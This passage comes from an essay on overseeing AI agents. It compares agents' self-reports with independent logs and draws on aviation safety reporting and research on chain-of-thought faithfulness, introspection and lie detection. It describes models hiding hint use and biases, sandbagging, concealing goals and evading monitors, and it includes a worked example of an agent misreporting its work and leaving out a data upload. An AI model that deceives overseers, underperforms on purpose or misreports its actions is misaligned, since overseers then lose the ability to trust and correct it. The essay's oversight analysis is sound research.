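Finally, suppose the agent considers reading the manager's private email to find out what a rival courier offered, then decides against it. The log has no action to record. If the agent wrote the thought down, a reader can find it, as investigators found the few Hugging Face agents that had considered warning a human. If it didn't, re-runs might show how often the agent reads the email, but not that it considered doing so this time.

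| Error | What might expose it without the agent's help | What only the agent could add |
|---|---|---|
| A guess presented as knowledge | Looking up the fact, or asking again in new conversations | That a correct and consistent answer was a guess |
| A right answer for a wrong reason | A re-run without the suspected influence | An influence that nobody suspects |
| An ambiguous instruction silently resolved | Comparing the instruction with the actions | Whether it noticed the ambiguity |
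| A check claimed to have been made mentally | Written reasoning, if there is any | Whether it made the check |
| Deliberate underperformance | Re-runs with different incentives | A motive that is present in every re-run |
| A biased choice among normal options | Paired re-runs over many jobs | Whether the bias decided this job |
| A harmful step considered and dropped | Written reasoning, if there is any | That it considered the step |

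Only the mental check and the dropped step clearly pass the test, and only when the agent doesn't faithfully write down its reasoning. A faithful record would also supply most of what the last column leaves to the agent. This class of errors is therefore smaller when an operator keeps a complete and accurate chain of thought, and larger when the model reasons without writing or writes something other than its real reasons.

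### Reasons that models leave out

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which a chain of thought can misrepresent how a model reached its answer, and a test for each:

- The model settles on an answer and then writes a justification for it. Researchers can plant a hint and see whether the model admits that the hint influenced it.
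- The model needs the extra text to compute the answer, but the words don't describe the computation. Researchers can alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes as expected.
- The model hides information in its choice or order of words. Researchers can reword the reasoning and see whether the model's performance drops.

Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish some evidence about their models' reasoning, but none reports a full set of these tests.

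In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 models whose weights are publicly available. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with hints towards a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted this as influence and had another model judge whether the chain of thought showed that the answer depended on the hint.

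It did so in 69.7% of 10,276 cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and size didn't explain the difference. Models disclosed a hint most often when it was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key (79.4%). They disclosed the professor's hint less often (53.9%), and a hint that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation least often (35.5%). An overseer reading these chains of thought would have learned more about apparent cheating than about ordinary social pressure.

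The rate depends heavily on what counts as an admission. When Young counted simple mentions of the hint, the rate for the professor hint rose to 97.3%. The models nearly always mentioned the professor but often seemed to base their answers on something else. In earlier research by Chen and colleagues, which Young set out to extend, Claude 3.7 Sonnet admitted using hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in Young's test. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of admission, so it may have little to do with the model's candour.

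Those hints pointed to wrong answers. A study by Cornish and Rogers, which Young cites, is more relevant to right answers reached for the wrong reason. On 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If this pattern holds more widely, models are least likely to disclose outside help when it leads them to a right answer, where checking the outcome would not reveal a problem.

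If the chain of thought is deleted, a user who sees only the final answer misses most of the models' acknowledgements of the hint. By a rough keyword count, Young's models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and never in its answers. Young suggests that the models suppress what they know. But Young had instructed them to select exactly one answer, and a short reply to a multiple-choice question wouldn't normally discuss a professor's opinion.

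*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the use of hint tests to measure faithfulness. Based on tests with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, it argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to an argument that it then uses and reports accurately. The stated reason would be real but incomplete. An overseer would still want to know about the hint, because the model would have answered differently without it.

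Some of the reasoning that models write out may be largely for show. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research that examined models' internal activity and found that they could settle on an answer early and then keep writing out reasoning.

Biased choices are especially hard to find by reading a model's responses, because the model gives a relevant reason each time. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. A language model suggested attributes that might affect the decisions. Software then produced two versions of each application, one with a suggested attribute and one without. The researchers reported a hidden bias if the attribute had a statistically significant effect and the tested model cited it in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

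Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it called the applicant's debts an insurmountable concern in one response and wrote that good credit outweighed them in the other. A loan officer reading either response alone would have found it sensible.

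Some of the smaller effects may not be real, since about a third of the reported biases have confidence intervals that include zero. Even a reliable effect of 3.7 points doesn't show whether religion decided a given application. Re-running that application without the sentence about religion wouldn't show this either, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

### Reasoning that models don't write

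A model can also do useful work that its text doesn't reflect. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that, without special training, leading models can use meaningless filler text to do extra computation before they answer.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tries to measure how much the model can do without a chain of thought. The researchers told Astra to answer immediately and confirmed that it wrote no reasoning. They then estimated the task length, measured by how long a person would need, at which Astra succeeds half the time. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, with a plausible range of 8 minutes to an hour, compared with about 3 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.5.

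This estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 sets of tasks, which left too few hard tasks to find its limit. The researchers added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assumed Astra would fail them all, which cut the estimate from 150 minutes to 19. The median across the real sets that gave usable estimates was 2 to 3 minutes, but this leaves out the tasks Astra found easiest.

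Scores on identical problems are more reliable. Without written reasoning, Astra solved 77% of a set of competition maths problems, against 39% for GPT-5.5. Adding the irrelevant numbers 1 to 500 to each prompt raised Astra's score by 12 points. Nobody could have learned from the text how Astra used the extra tokens.

A model like this could easily check a courier's totals without leaving a trace, so an overseer can no longer treat a missing calculation as good evidence that the check never happened. The model could also briefly consider reading the manager's email without writing anything about it.

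The reasoning Astra does write is also less useful to monitors than its predecessor's. OpenAI adds that Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, but it found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text.

The Stack reports that OpenAI is confident that changes to Astra's architecture didn't cause the decline. Outsiders can't easily check this. Davies and Bearman want developers to give qualified third parties the raw reasoning and the relevant details of each model's architecture. The problem isn't confined to OpenAI. Davies and Bearman also report that Google DeepMind considers its new Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its reasoning is still legible and informative.

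### Whether the agent has anything to disclose

An agent can report reasoning it did not write down only if it has some internal access to what it did. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for calling a model's statement about its internal state introspective. The statement must be accurate, and it must depend on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different statement. The model must reach it internally, not by rereading its own output. The statement must also come from some recognition of the state, since a model might say "love" only because something pushed it towards that word.

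For these errors, the agent's internal access to its motive matters most. If the agent infers its motive by rereading the transcript, an outsider with the same transcript could have inferred it too.

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested this by planting concepts in Claude models. In one test, Lindsey recorded the internal activity that text in capital letters produced and subtracted the activity that ordinary text produced. Lindsey then told Claude Opus 4.1 that someone might insert thoughts into its processing, and added the resulting pattern to its internal activity. The model replied that it noticed an unexpected thought related to loudness or shouting. With the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the planted concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey warns that the models may have invented the other details they gave about the experience.

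Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking about a motive. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and asked about it. The model called it an accident. When Lindsey also planted the concept of bread in the model's activity from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. It apparently uses its earlier internal state to decide whether it meant to write something, which is what an agent would need to do to report a motive. But its second answer was wrong, because Lindsey had supplied the word.

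*Latent Introspection* (2026) rules out the explanation that a model reads the answer from the conversation. The researchers planted a concept while the model processed the first turn and removed it before the second, so the text was the same with or without the concept. Under some prompts, the model's responses still contained information about which concept was planted. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also finds a causal link between planted changes and the model's reports, and evidence that the model regulates what it reports before it answers. It may therefore hold information about its own state that it doesn't express.

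These experiments show that self-reports can have a real internal basis, but not that an agent can explain why it picked a courier. Even the best models missed four out of five of the concepts that researchers planted at a chosen strength, and those concepts are simpler than a reason that emerged from hours of work.

### Getting a model to say what it knows

An agent may know about an error and still not admit it. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, tried to get the truth from Claude models at Anthropic in five situations. They defined a lie as a statement that the model believes is false, whether or not it intends to deceive:

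- The model gave wrong answers when a user seemed to intend harm.
- It lied to play a role, such as a campaign worker defending a candidate.
- The researchers had trained it to do maths well only when the prompt contained a password.
- They had trained it to follow coded instructions and deny doing so.
- Earlier researchers had trained it to pursue a hidden goal and conceal it.

At first, the models were honest in 27% of cases on average. The researchers then trained them on unrelated examples in which a model answered honestly despite instructions to deceive, and this raised the average to 52%. Prompts that called for honesty raised it further, to 65%. The model with the hidden goal improved least, answering honestly 10% of the time with prompting alone and 36% of the time after honesty training.

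The password experiment imitates deliberate underperformance. The best honesty technique recovered 58% of the model's full ability. Adding random noise to the model's internal activity also worked very well here, though it generally didn't in the other situations. So an overseer might expose some underperformance without relying on what the agent says.

Wang and colleagues also quoted the models' statements back to them in a new conversation and asked whether the statements contained falsehoods. The average AUROC was 0.82, where 0.5 is chance, and honesty training raised it to 0.88. Also giving the judge the model's chain of thought improved the score by only about 0.02 in the three situations where the researchers could test this. Training a model to lie evidently hadn't taught it to defend the lie in every context, but the researchers made little effort to build models that would.

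*Split Personality Training* set a harder problem for an outside reader. The researchers used a version of the open model Llama that had learned to exploit fictional flaws in the way training scored its answers, and to deny it. For example, it mentioned countries' populations where they weren't relevant, because it had learned that this would please the scorer. They then added the separate honest reporter and asked three reviewers to find the affected answers:

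| Reviewer | Affected answers flagged | Normal answers correctly passed |
|---|---:|---:|
| The model itself, without the honest reporter | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama, with no knowledge of the flaws | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The honest reporter | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The honest reporter often identified the exact flaw, information that ordinary Llama didn't have. But the model had learned about these flaws in training, so it could have recognised one in an answer without remembering why it wrote that answer. The most accurate version of the reporter, which averaged 96% across the two kinds of answer, also reprocessed the conversation with its extra weights switched on. Versions that worked from the original internal states averaged 85–87%.

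In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to measure how much information the reporter had about the original reasoning. When they paired answers with the wrong instructions, accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points for a reporter trained and tested on its own model's answers, and by 4.5 points for one trained and tested on another model's. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to self-knowledge. This estimate is rough because other differences between the two sets of answers could have contributed.

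Without training on invented statistics, the honest reporter was very bad at detecting them. The researchers suggest that a model may invent a figure without representing it as false. If so, the agent that guessed the courier's ten-day figure might not have represented it as a guess. The error would then fail the test, because even the agent could not disclose it.

### What an uncheckable report is worth

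A sceptic can object that an agent's reports are weakest as evidence of errors that no other record could reveal, which are the errors overseers most need it to report. Overseers can't check these reports against another record, and earlier experiments found models confessing to traits they didn't have.

The password experiment shows that an admission can be weak evidence of an error. After the model answered a maths problem, the researchers had it write the user's next message. That message pointed out an error after 77% of incorrect solutions, but also after 40% of correct ones. If half of all solutions were wrong, such a message would raise the chance of an error only from 50% to 66%.

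Pilots' reports have two advantages over an agent's. A pilot who admits a mistake usually risks at least some embarrassment, while a developer may have rewarded the agent for admitting mistakes. Pilots also judge independently, so if a hundred of them complain that the same chart is confusing, each has reached that conclusion separately. A hundred runs of one model may produce the same admission because of one trained habit.

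But an airline can use a sole-source report as a lead, even though the report can't prove that an event happened. Wang and colleagues consider confessions clearly useful to an auditor who can follow them up. After honesty training and prompting, the model with the hidden goal listed specific habits, including a tendency to put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. An auditor can test that by asking for recipes. The researchers also found that asking the untrained model four times, with a prompt that encouraged honesty, could work about as well as asking the best trained version once. An auditor who can check the answers can therefore keep asking and investigate what the model reports.

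The company in the courier example could do the same. If the agent says it guessed the ten-day figure, someone can phone the courier. If it says the manager's note influenced it, the company can run the job again without the note. If it admits it never checked the totals, someone can check them.

No follow-up, however, could establish that the agent considered reading the manager's email and then dropped the plan. The company can still ask why the agent had access to the email. If the job didn't require it, removing the access would be sensible even if the agent had made the story up.

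## Comparing the agent's account with the independent record

An overseer who can't check one of an agent's admissions can still assess how candid the agent has been about errors that appear in other records. This requires comparing the agent's reports with those records error by error, as airlines have learned to do with pilots.

### How airlines join reports to recordings

EOFDM's *Breaking the Silos* (2024), a guide by a forum of European operators, reports that 98% of the 46 aircraft operators that answered a 2023 survey used flight data together with staff reports. In a similar survey in 2018, operators named time and resources as the main obstacles. To match a report with flight data, an analyst needs details that identify the flight in both, such as the aircraft's tail number and departure time. The report can then add the controller's instructions, the weather, and the crew's reasons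 for their actions.

Some of the most useful cases are those that only one source reveals. One crew reported that their aircraft had swung to the right while braking after landing and had nearly left the side of the runway. Analysts then searched two months of flight data and found that many pilots were steering with the tiller, a hand control for the nose wheel, at well over 60 knots, against the manufacturer's advice. At high speed the aircraft limits how far the nose wheel can turn, without warning the pilot. Under hard braking the limit rises quickly, so the wheel can suddenly turn further. The airline's safety department hadn't known about the habit, and nobody looked for it until the crew reported the incident.

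When flight data show a significant incident that nobody reported, the CAA's *AMC1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*, guidance for British airlines, calls for the crew to file a report. If the airline needs context, its gatekeeper can ask the crew in confidence.

After introducing a new aircraft type, a turboprop operator found several brief stall warnings in its flight data and discussed them with each pilot. Some pilots hadn't noticed the warning because it lasted less than a second. The operator raised the take-off speed and added the conditions to its simulator training, and the warnings stopped within eight months.

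EOFDM warns that crews who receive such questions may feel watched and lectured. It also points out that people stop reporting a recurring problem once they are used to it or think everyone knows about it. An airline that counted only reports could mistake the drop in reports for an improvement, so it should use flight data to check whether the problem has gone away.

### Pooling both sources nationally

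A single airline may see a rare problem only once. After a crew took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006 and crashed, analysts searched 5.4 million records and found 116 earlier wrong-runway events. An FAA official told AeroSafety World that probably no airline's own database would have shown more than one of them.

In 2007, the FAA and the industry launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), a programme to pool such information. ASIAS studied the terrain warnings near mountain airports. The FAA (2020) told Congress that by March 2020 the programme included 45 commercial airlines and held over 31 million flight recordings and 500,000 safety reports. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the data as a trusted third party, and participants agree not to use it for punishment.

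Protecting pilots made it harder to match their reports with flight recordings. *Voluntary Aviation Safety Information-Sharing Process* (Chidester, 2007) describes a forerunner of that process that kept recordings and reports in separate archives. The only flight details it kept with each report were the month, the airports and the aircraft model. If an airline flew a route three times a day with one model, about 90 recordings from a month could match a report about that route.

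ASIAS later developed a method called Fusion, which assembles radar data into a single track for the whole flight, then adds the flight recording, reports from pilots and controllers, and other data such as the weather. It encrypts and removes the details that identify the flight before combining the sources. Presumably the encrypted details let software match records without revealing the flight to an analyst. The FAA completed the first demonstration with pilots' reports and flight data in 2015, eight years after ASIAS began. In 2020 analysts were still merging the data by hand, which the FAA called laborious.

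Overseers can link a report to the matching log more easily for an AI agent than for a flight, because software can attach a run identifier to every record without exposing anybody to punishment. Deciding which statements in the agent's report correspond to which entries in the log is harder.

### Matching claims to records

An overseer could compare a final message with the independent record in five steps:

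1. Split the message into claims that could each be true or false separately.
2. Decide which record would settle each claim, and who writes that record, before looking at it.
3. Find the log entry, or run an outcome check, and make sure it concerns the same object at the same stage of the work.
4. Mark the claim as confirmed, contradicted or uncheckable.
5. Go through the log in the other direction and look for important actions that the message doesn't mention.

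The three labels follow the verdicts that Zhao proposes for companies' claims about their agents. Imagine that a shop asks an agent to remove duplicate addresses from its mailing list. The shop has kept its own copy of the list, and its database logs every change. The agent reports:

"I backed up the mailing list, then removed 212 duplicates. I changed nothing else in the database. The validation script passes. Where two entries differed, I kept the newer one because it was more likely to be current."

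| Claim | Independent record | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The agent removed 212 entries | The list is 212 entries shorter than the shop's copy | Confirmed |
| All 212 were duplicates | Nine of the removed addresses no longer appear anywhere in the list | Contradicted |
| It made the backup first | The backup began four minutes after the deletions | Contradicted |
| It changed nothing else in the database | The database's log shows no other changes | Confirmed, if the log is complete |
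| The validation script passes | The script passed, but before the last 30 deletions | Uncheckable until someone runs it again |
| It kept the newer entry of each pair | The two lists show that it did | Confirmed |
| It did so because newer entries were more likely to be current | None outside the agent's own text | Uncheckable |

The first sentence of the report contains three of these claims, only one of which is true. A reviewer who looked up "removed 212 duplicates" and found 212 deletions might have stopped checking at that point.

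*AgentSWE* (2026) describes a timing problem in a real report. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that the final version of its program produced the required output in both test cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

Confirming that something didn't happen requires a complete record. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes software that checks whether an action is present by looking in the log entries a claim cites, but searches every recorded tool call before accepting that an action is absent. In one of Zhao's invented cases, a server has lost an hour of its permission records, so nobody can tell whether a person approved an email sent in that hour. One unapproved email would contradict the claim that a person approves every email, but confirming the claim requires records for all of them.

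The fifth step matters because a report can be accurate and still omit the worst error. For example, the gateway's log might show that the agent also uploaded the mailing list to a file-sharing site, which its message didn't mention. The overseer should ask the agent whether it sent the list anywhere before showing it the log entry, because an admission made after seeing the evidence is weak evidence of candour.

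The record can contradict an agent's claim even when the agent was honest and did good work. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) rechecked ten claims by agents that they had fixed faults in a working system. Four failed. The most common problem, found in two of the four, was the wrong location for the fix. Ten claims from one system can't establish how often this happens, but they show why a person should look at a mismatch before calling it dishonest.

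### How well matching works

Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports, claim by claim, from randomly sampled sessions between developers and coding agents. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%).

They also built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to extract the claims from a report and compare each with the record of the work. They tested it on 419 of the reports against a simpler method, in which the same model was given the same material and asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The detector scored 93% on macro-F1, which averages performance on faithful and unfaithful reports and is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms. The simpler method scored about 13 percentage points less, so breaking a report into claims helps considerably even when the model is the same. But the researchers judged the reports from the same records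 that the detector saw, so the score can't account for errors that left no trace in those records.

Their study also gives an idea of how many claims can't be checked. The researchers collected 395 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. For 56 of these claims (14%), they couldn't establish from the records what had gone wrong. These cases resemble sole-source reports, since the agent's admission is important evidence that the records can't confirm or refute. But the admission is weaker evidence than a pilot's report, because the agent made it only after a complaint and may simply have been agreeing with the user. The share of uncheckable claims could also be quite different among claims that users didn't challenge.

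### Estimating what both channels missed

Once an overseer has matched the agent's disclosures to the log, they can use the size of the overlap to estimate how many errors neither one revealed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking and releasing some fish and then checking what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose that over several months the logs reveal 200 errors, the agent reports 60, and 40 errors appear in both groups. Of the 60 errors that the agent reported, the logs caught two-thirds. If the logs catch two-thirds of all errors, then the 200 they caught are two-thirds of 300. As a formula, with N for the total number of errors:

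N = (found in logs × self-reported) / found by both = (200 × 60) / 40 = 300

The two channels together found 200 + 60 − 40 = 220 different errors, so they missed an estimated 80.

| | Agent reported the error | Agent didn't report it |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Logs revealed the error** | 40 | 160 |
| **Logs didn't reveal it** | 20 | 80 (estimated) |

The Cranfield researchers couldn't have made this calculation for pilots because they hadn't counted reports of errors that the recorder missed. Even with all three counts, chance makes the estimate imprecise. By a standard approximation, the 95% range here is about 250 to 345 errors in total, so both channels missed roughly 30 to 125 of them.

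The counts also have to be accurate. If the overseer failed to recognise ten of the 40 matches because the agent described those errors differently, the estimate would rise from 300 to 400. If ten of the agent's 20 unmatched admissions were false confessions, the correct estimate would be 250.

### When the estimate fails

The formula works only if the agent admits unlogged errors at the same rate as logged ones. In the example, the agent admitted 40 of the 200 logged errors, or 20%, and another 20 errors that weren't in the logs. If those 20 are also 20% of the unlogged errors, there were 100 unlogged errors, and 80 of them are still unknown.

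If the agent admitted only 10% of its unlogged errors, the same 20 admissions would imply 200 unlogged errors, of which 180 would still be unknown. The three counts would be the same as before, so the overseer could not tell from them that the estimate was too low.

This can happen without dishonesty. An agent is likely to notice that it has deleted a table, and the logs are likely to record the deletion, but a misread instruction may appear in neither the agent's account nor the logs. Conspicuous errors then make the overlap too large, and the estimate comes out too low. An agent might instead leave out an error that the user can already see in the log and mention only the less obvious ones, which would make the estimate too high.

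Airlines also make crew reports depend on flight data when they find an event in the data and ask the crew for a report. Counting that report among the events found in both records would make pilots seem more candid than they were. On an audit form published by the UK Flight Safety Committee (UKFSC), operators are asked to give the number of reports they requested retrospectively, so these can be separated from the rest. For AI agents, an overseer should count only what the agent disclosed before anyone asked about a particular log entry.

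Errors that no log could record make the problem worse. If the agent makes 100 such errors on top of the original 300, for example in checks it claimed to have made mentally, and admits none of them, all three counts stay the same and the formula still gives 300 when the true total is 400. If it admits 20 of them, self-reports rise to 80 and the formula correctly gives 400. But to rely on that figure, the overseer would already have to know that the agent was equally candid about both kinds of error.

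### Can candour on checkable errors be trusted elsewhere?

An agent may be less candid where its account can't be checked against the logs. If it admits 95% of its logged errors, that seems to be a reason to believe it about what the logs don't cover, and most of us would reason this way about a person.

Training may make an agent's candour about logged errors a poor guide to its candour about unlogged ones. Suppose a developer compares an agent's reports with its logs and lowers the reward whenever the agent omits a logged error. An agent that admits every error and one that admits only logged errors will earn the same reward for their logged errors. If admitting an unlogged error lowers the score by making the work look worse, the agent that admits only logged errors will do better overall. The developer would see the share of logged errors admitted rise towards 100%, while the share of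 unlogged errors admitted fell.

This requires the agent to have some idea of what the overseer can see. Agents can act on such beliefs even when they are mistaken. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents went to great lengths to get past a check of their transcripts that OpenAI wasn't running.

An overseer could respond by recording some actions without the agent's knowledge, then comparing how often the agent admits errors in those actions with how often it admits errors it knows are on record. If the agent admitted 20% of the errors it knew were logged and 10% of the secretly logged ones, the overseer could use the 10% rate to correct the earlier estimate of missed errors from 80 to 180.

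Developers already use hidden checks to measure agents' work. The browser experiment had hidden conditions for success, and software benchmarks keep some tests secret. Using hidden logs to compare an agent's candour in this way appears to be only a proposal. It would work badly on a model that assumes it is always being observed, because it might be equally candid about both kinds of error during the test and less candid later.

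Random audits don't require secrecy. People examine a random sample of runs in depth by reading the transcripts, repeating the tests and checking the results. If the two channels had missed 80 errors, a thorough audit of 10% of the runs should find about 8 of them. Finding 18 would suggest that the estimate of 80 was much too low. Yang and colleagues' study of randomly sampled reports was in effect such an audit, so the method is practical for measurement.

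Audits could also influence training. If admitting an error costs the agent an amount c in reward, and an audit would catch a concealed error with probability a, then the penalty d for concealment has to satisfy

a × d > c

If an audit has a 10% chance of discovering an error, the penalty for hiding it must be more than ten times what the agent loses by admitting it. No penalty is large enough for an error that no audit could find. Using random audits to train agents to disclose more still seems to be a proposal.

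A developer could instead reduce the penalty for admitting errors. OpenAI has tried this in its confession experiments, where an admission never lowers the reward for the original work. Aviation goes further by favoring reports that nobody forced, with ASAP committees ignoring lateness when a pilot's report is the only evidence. The equivalent for agents would be a larger reward for admitting an error that the logs couldn't have revealed. This appears to be untested, and an agent could collect the reward by inventing errors. The developer couldn't catch it because the reward is for admissions that the logs can't confirm.

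Hidden checks could partly solve this problem. The developer would give the larger reward only when the agent admitted an error that it believed was unrecorded but that a secret record confirmed, and would penalise any admission that the secret record disproved. The agent would then have a reason to be candid without knowing what the overseer could see. The developer would still be relying on the agent's habit of candour to extend to errors that no record could capture, such as a harmful plan that the agent considered and dropped.

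Wang and colleagues made models more honest on average by training them on unrelated examples of honesty, which is some evidence that honesty can carry over. They could measure this because they knew what each model was hiding. But the model with a hidden goal remained much less honest than the average, so an overseer who judged that model by the average would have trusted it too much.

Until researchers have measured how much less candid an agent is about some kinds of error than others, it is more honest to give a range than a single estimate. In the example, the log and the agent's reports both missed 80 errors if the agent was equally candid about logged and unlogged errors, 180 if it was half as candid about unlogged ones, and 280 if it was a third as candid. Hidden checks and audits could narrow that range for errors that leave some trace.
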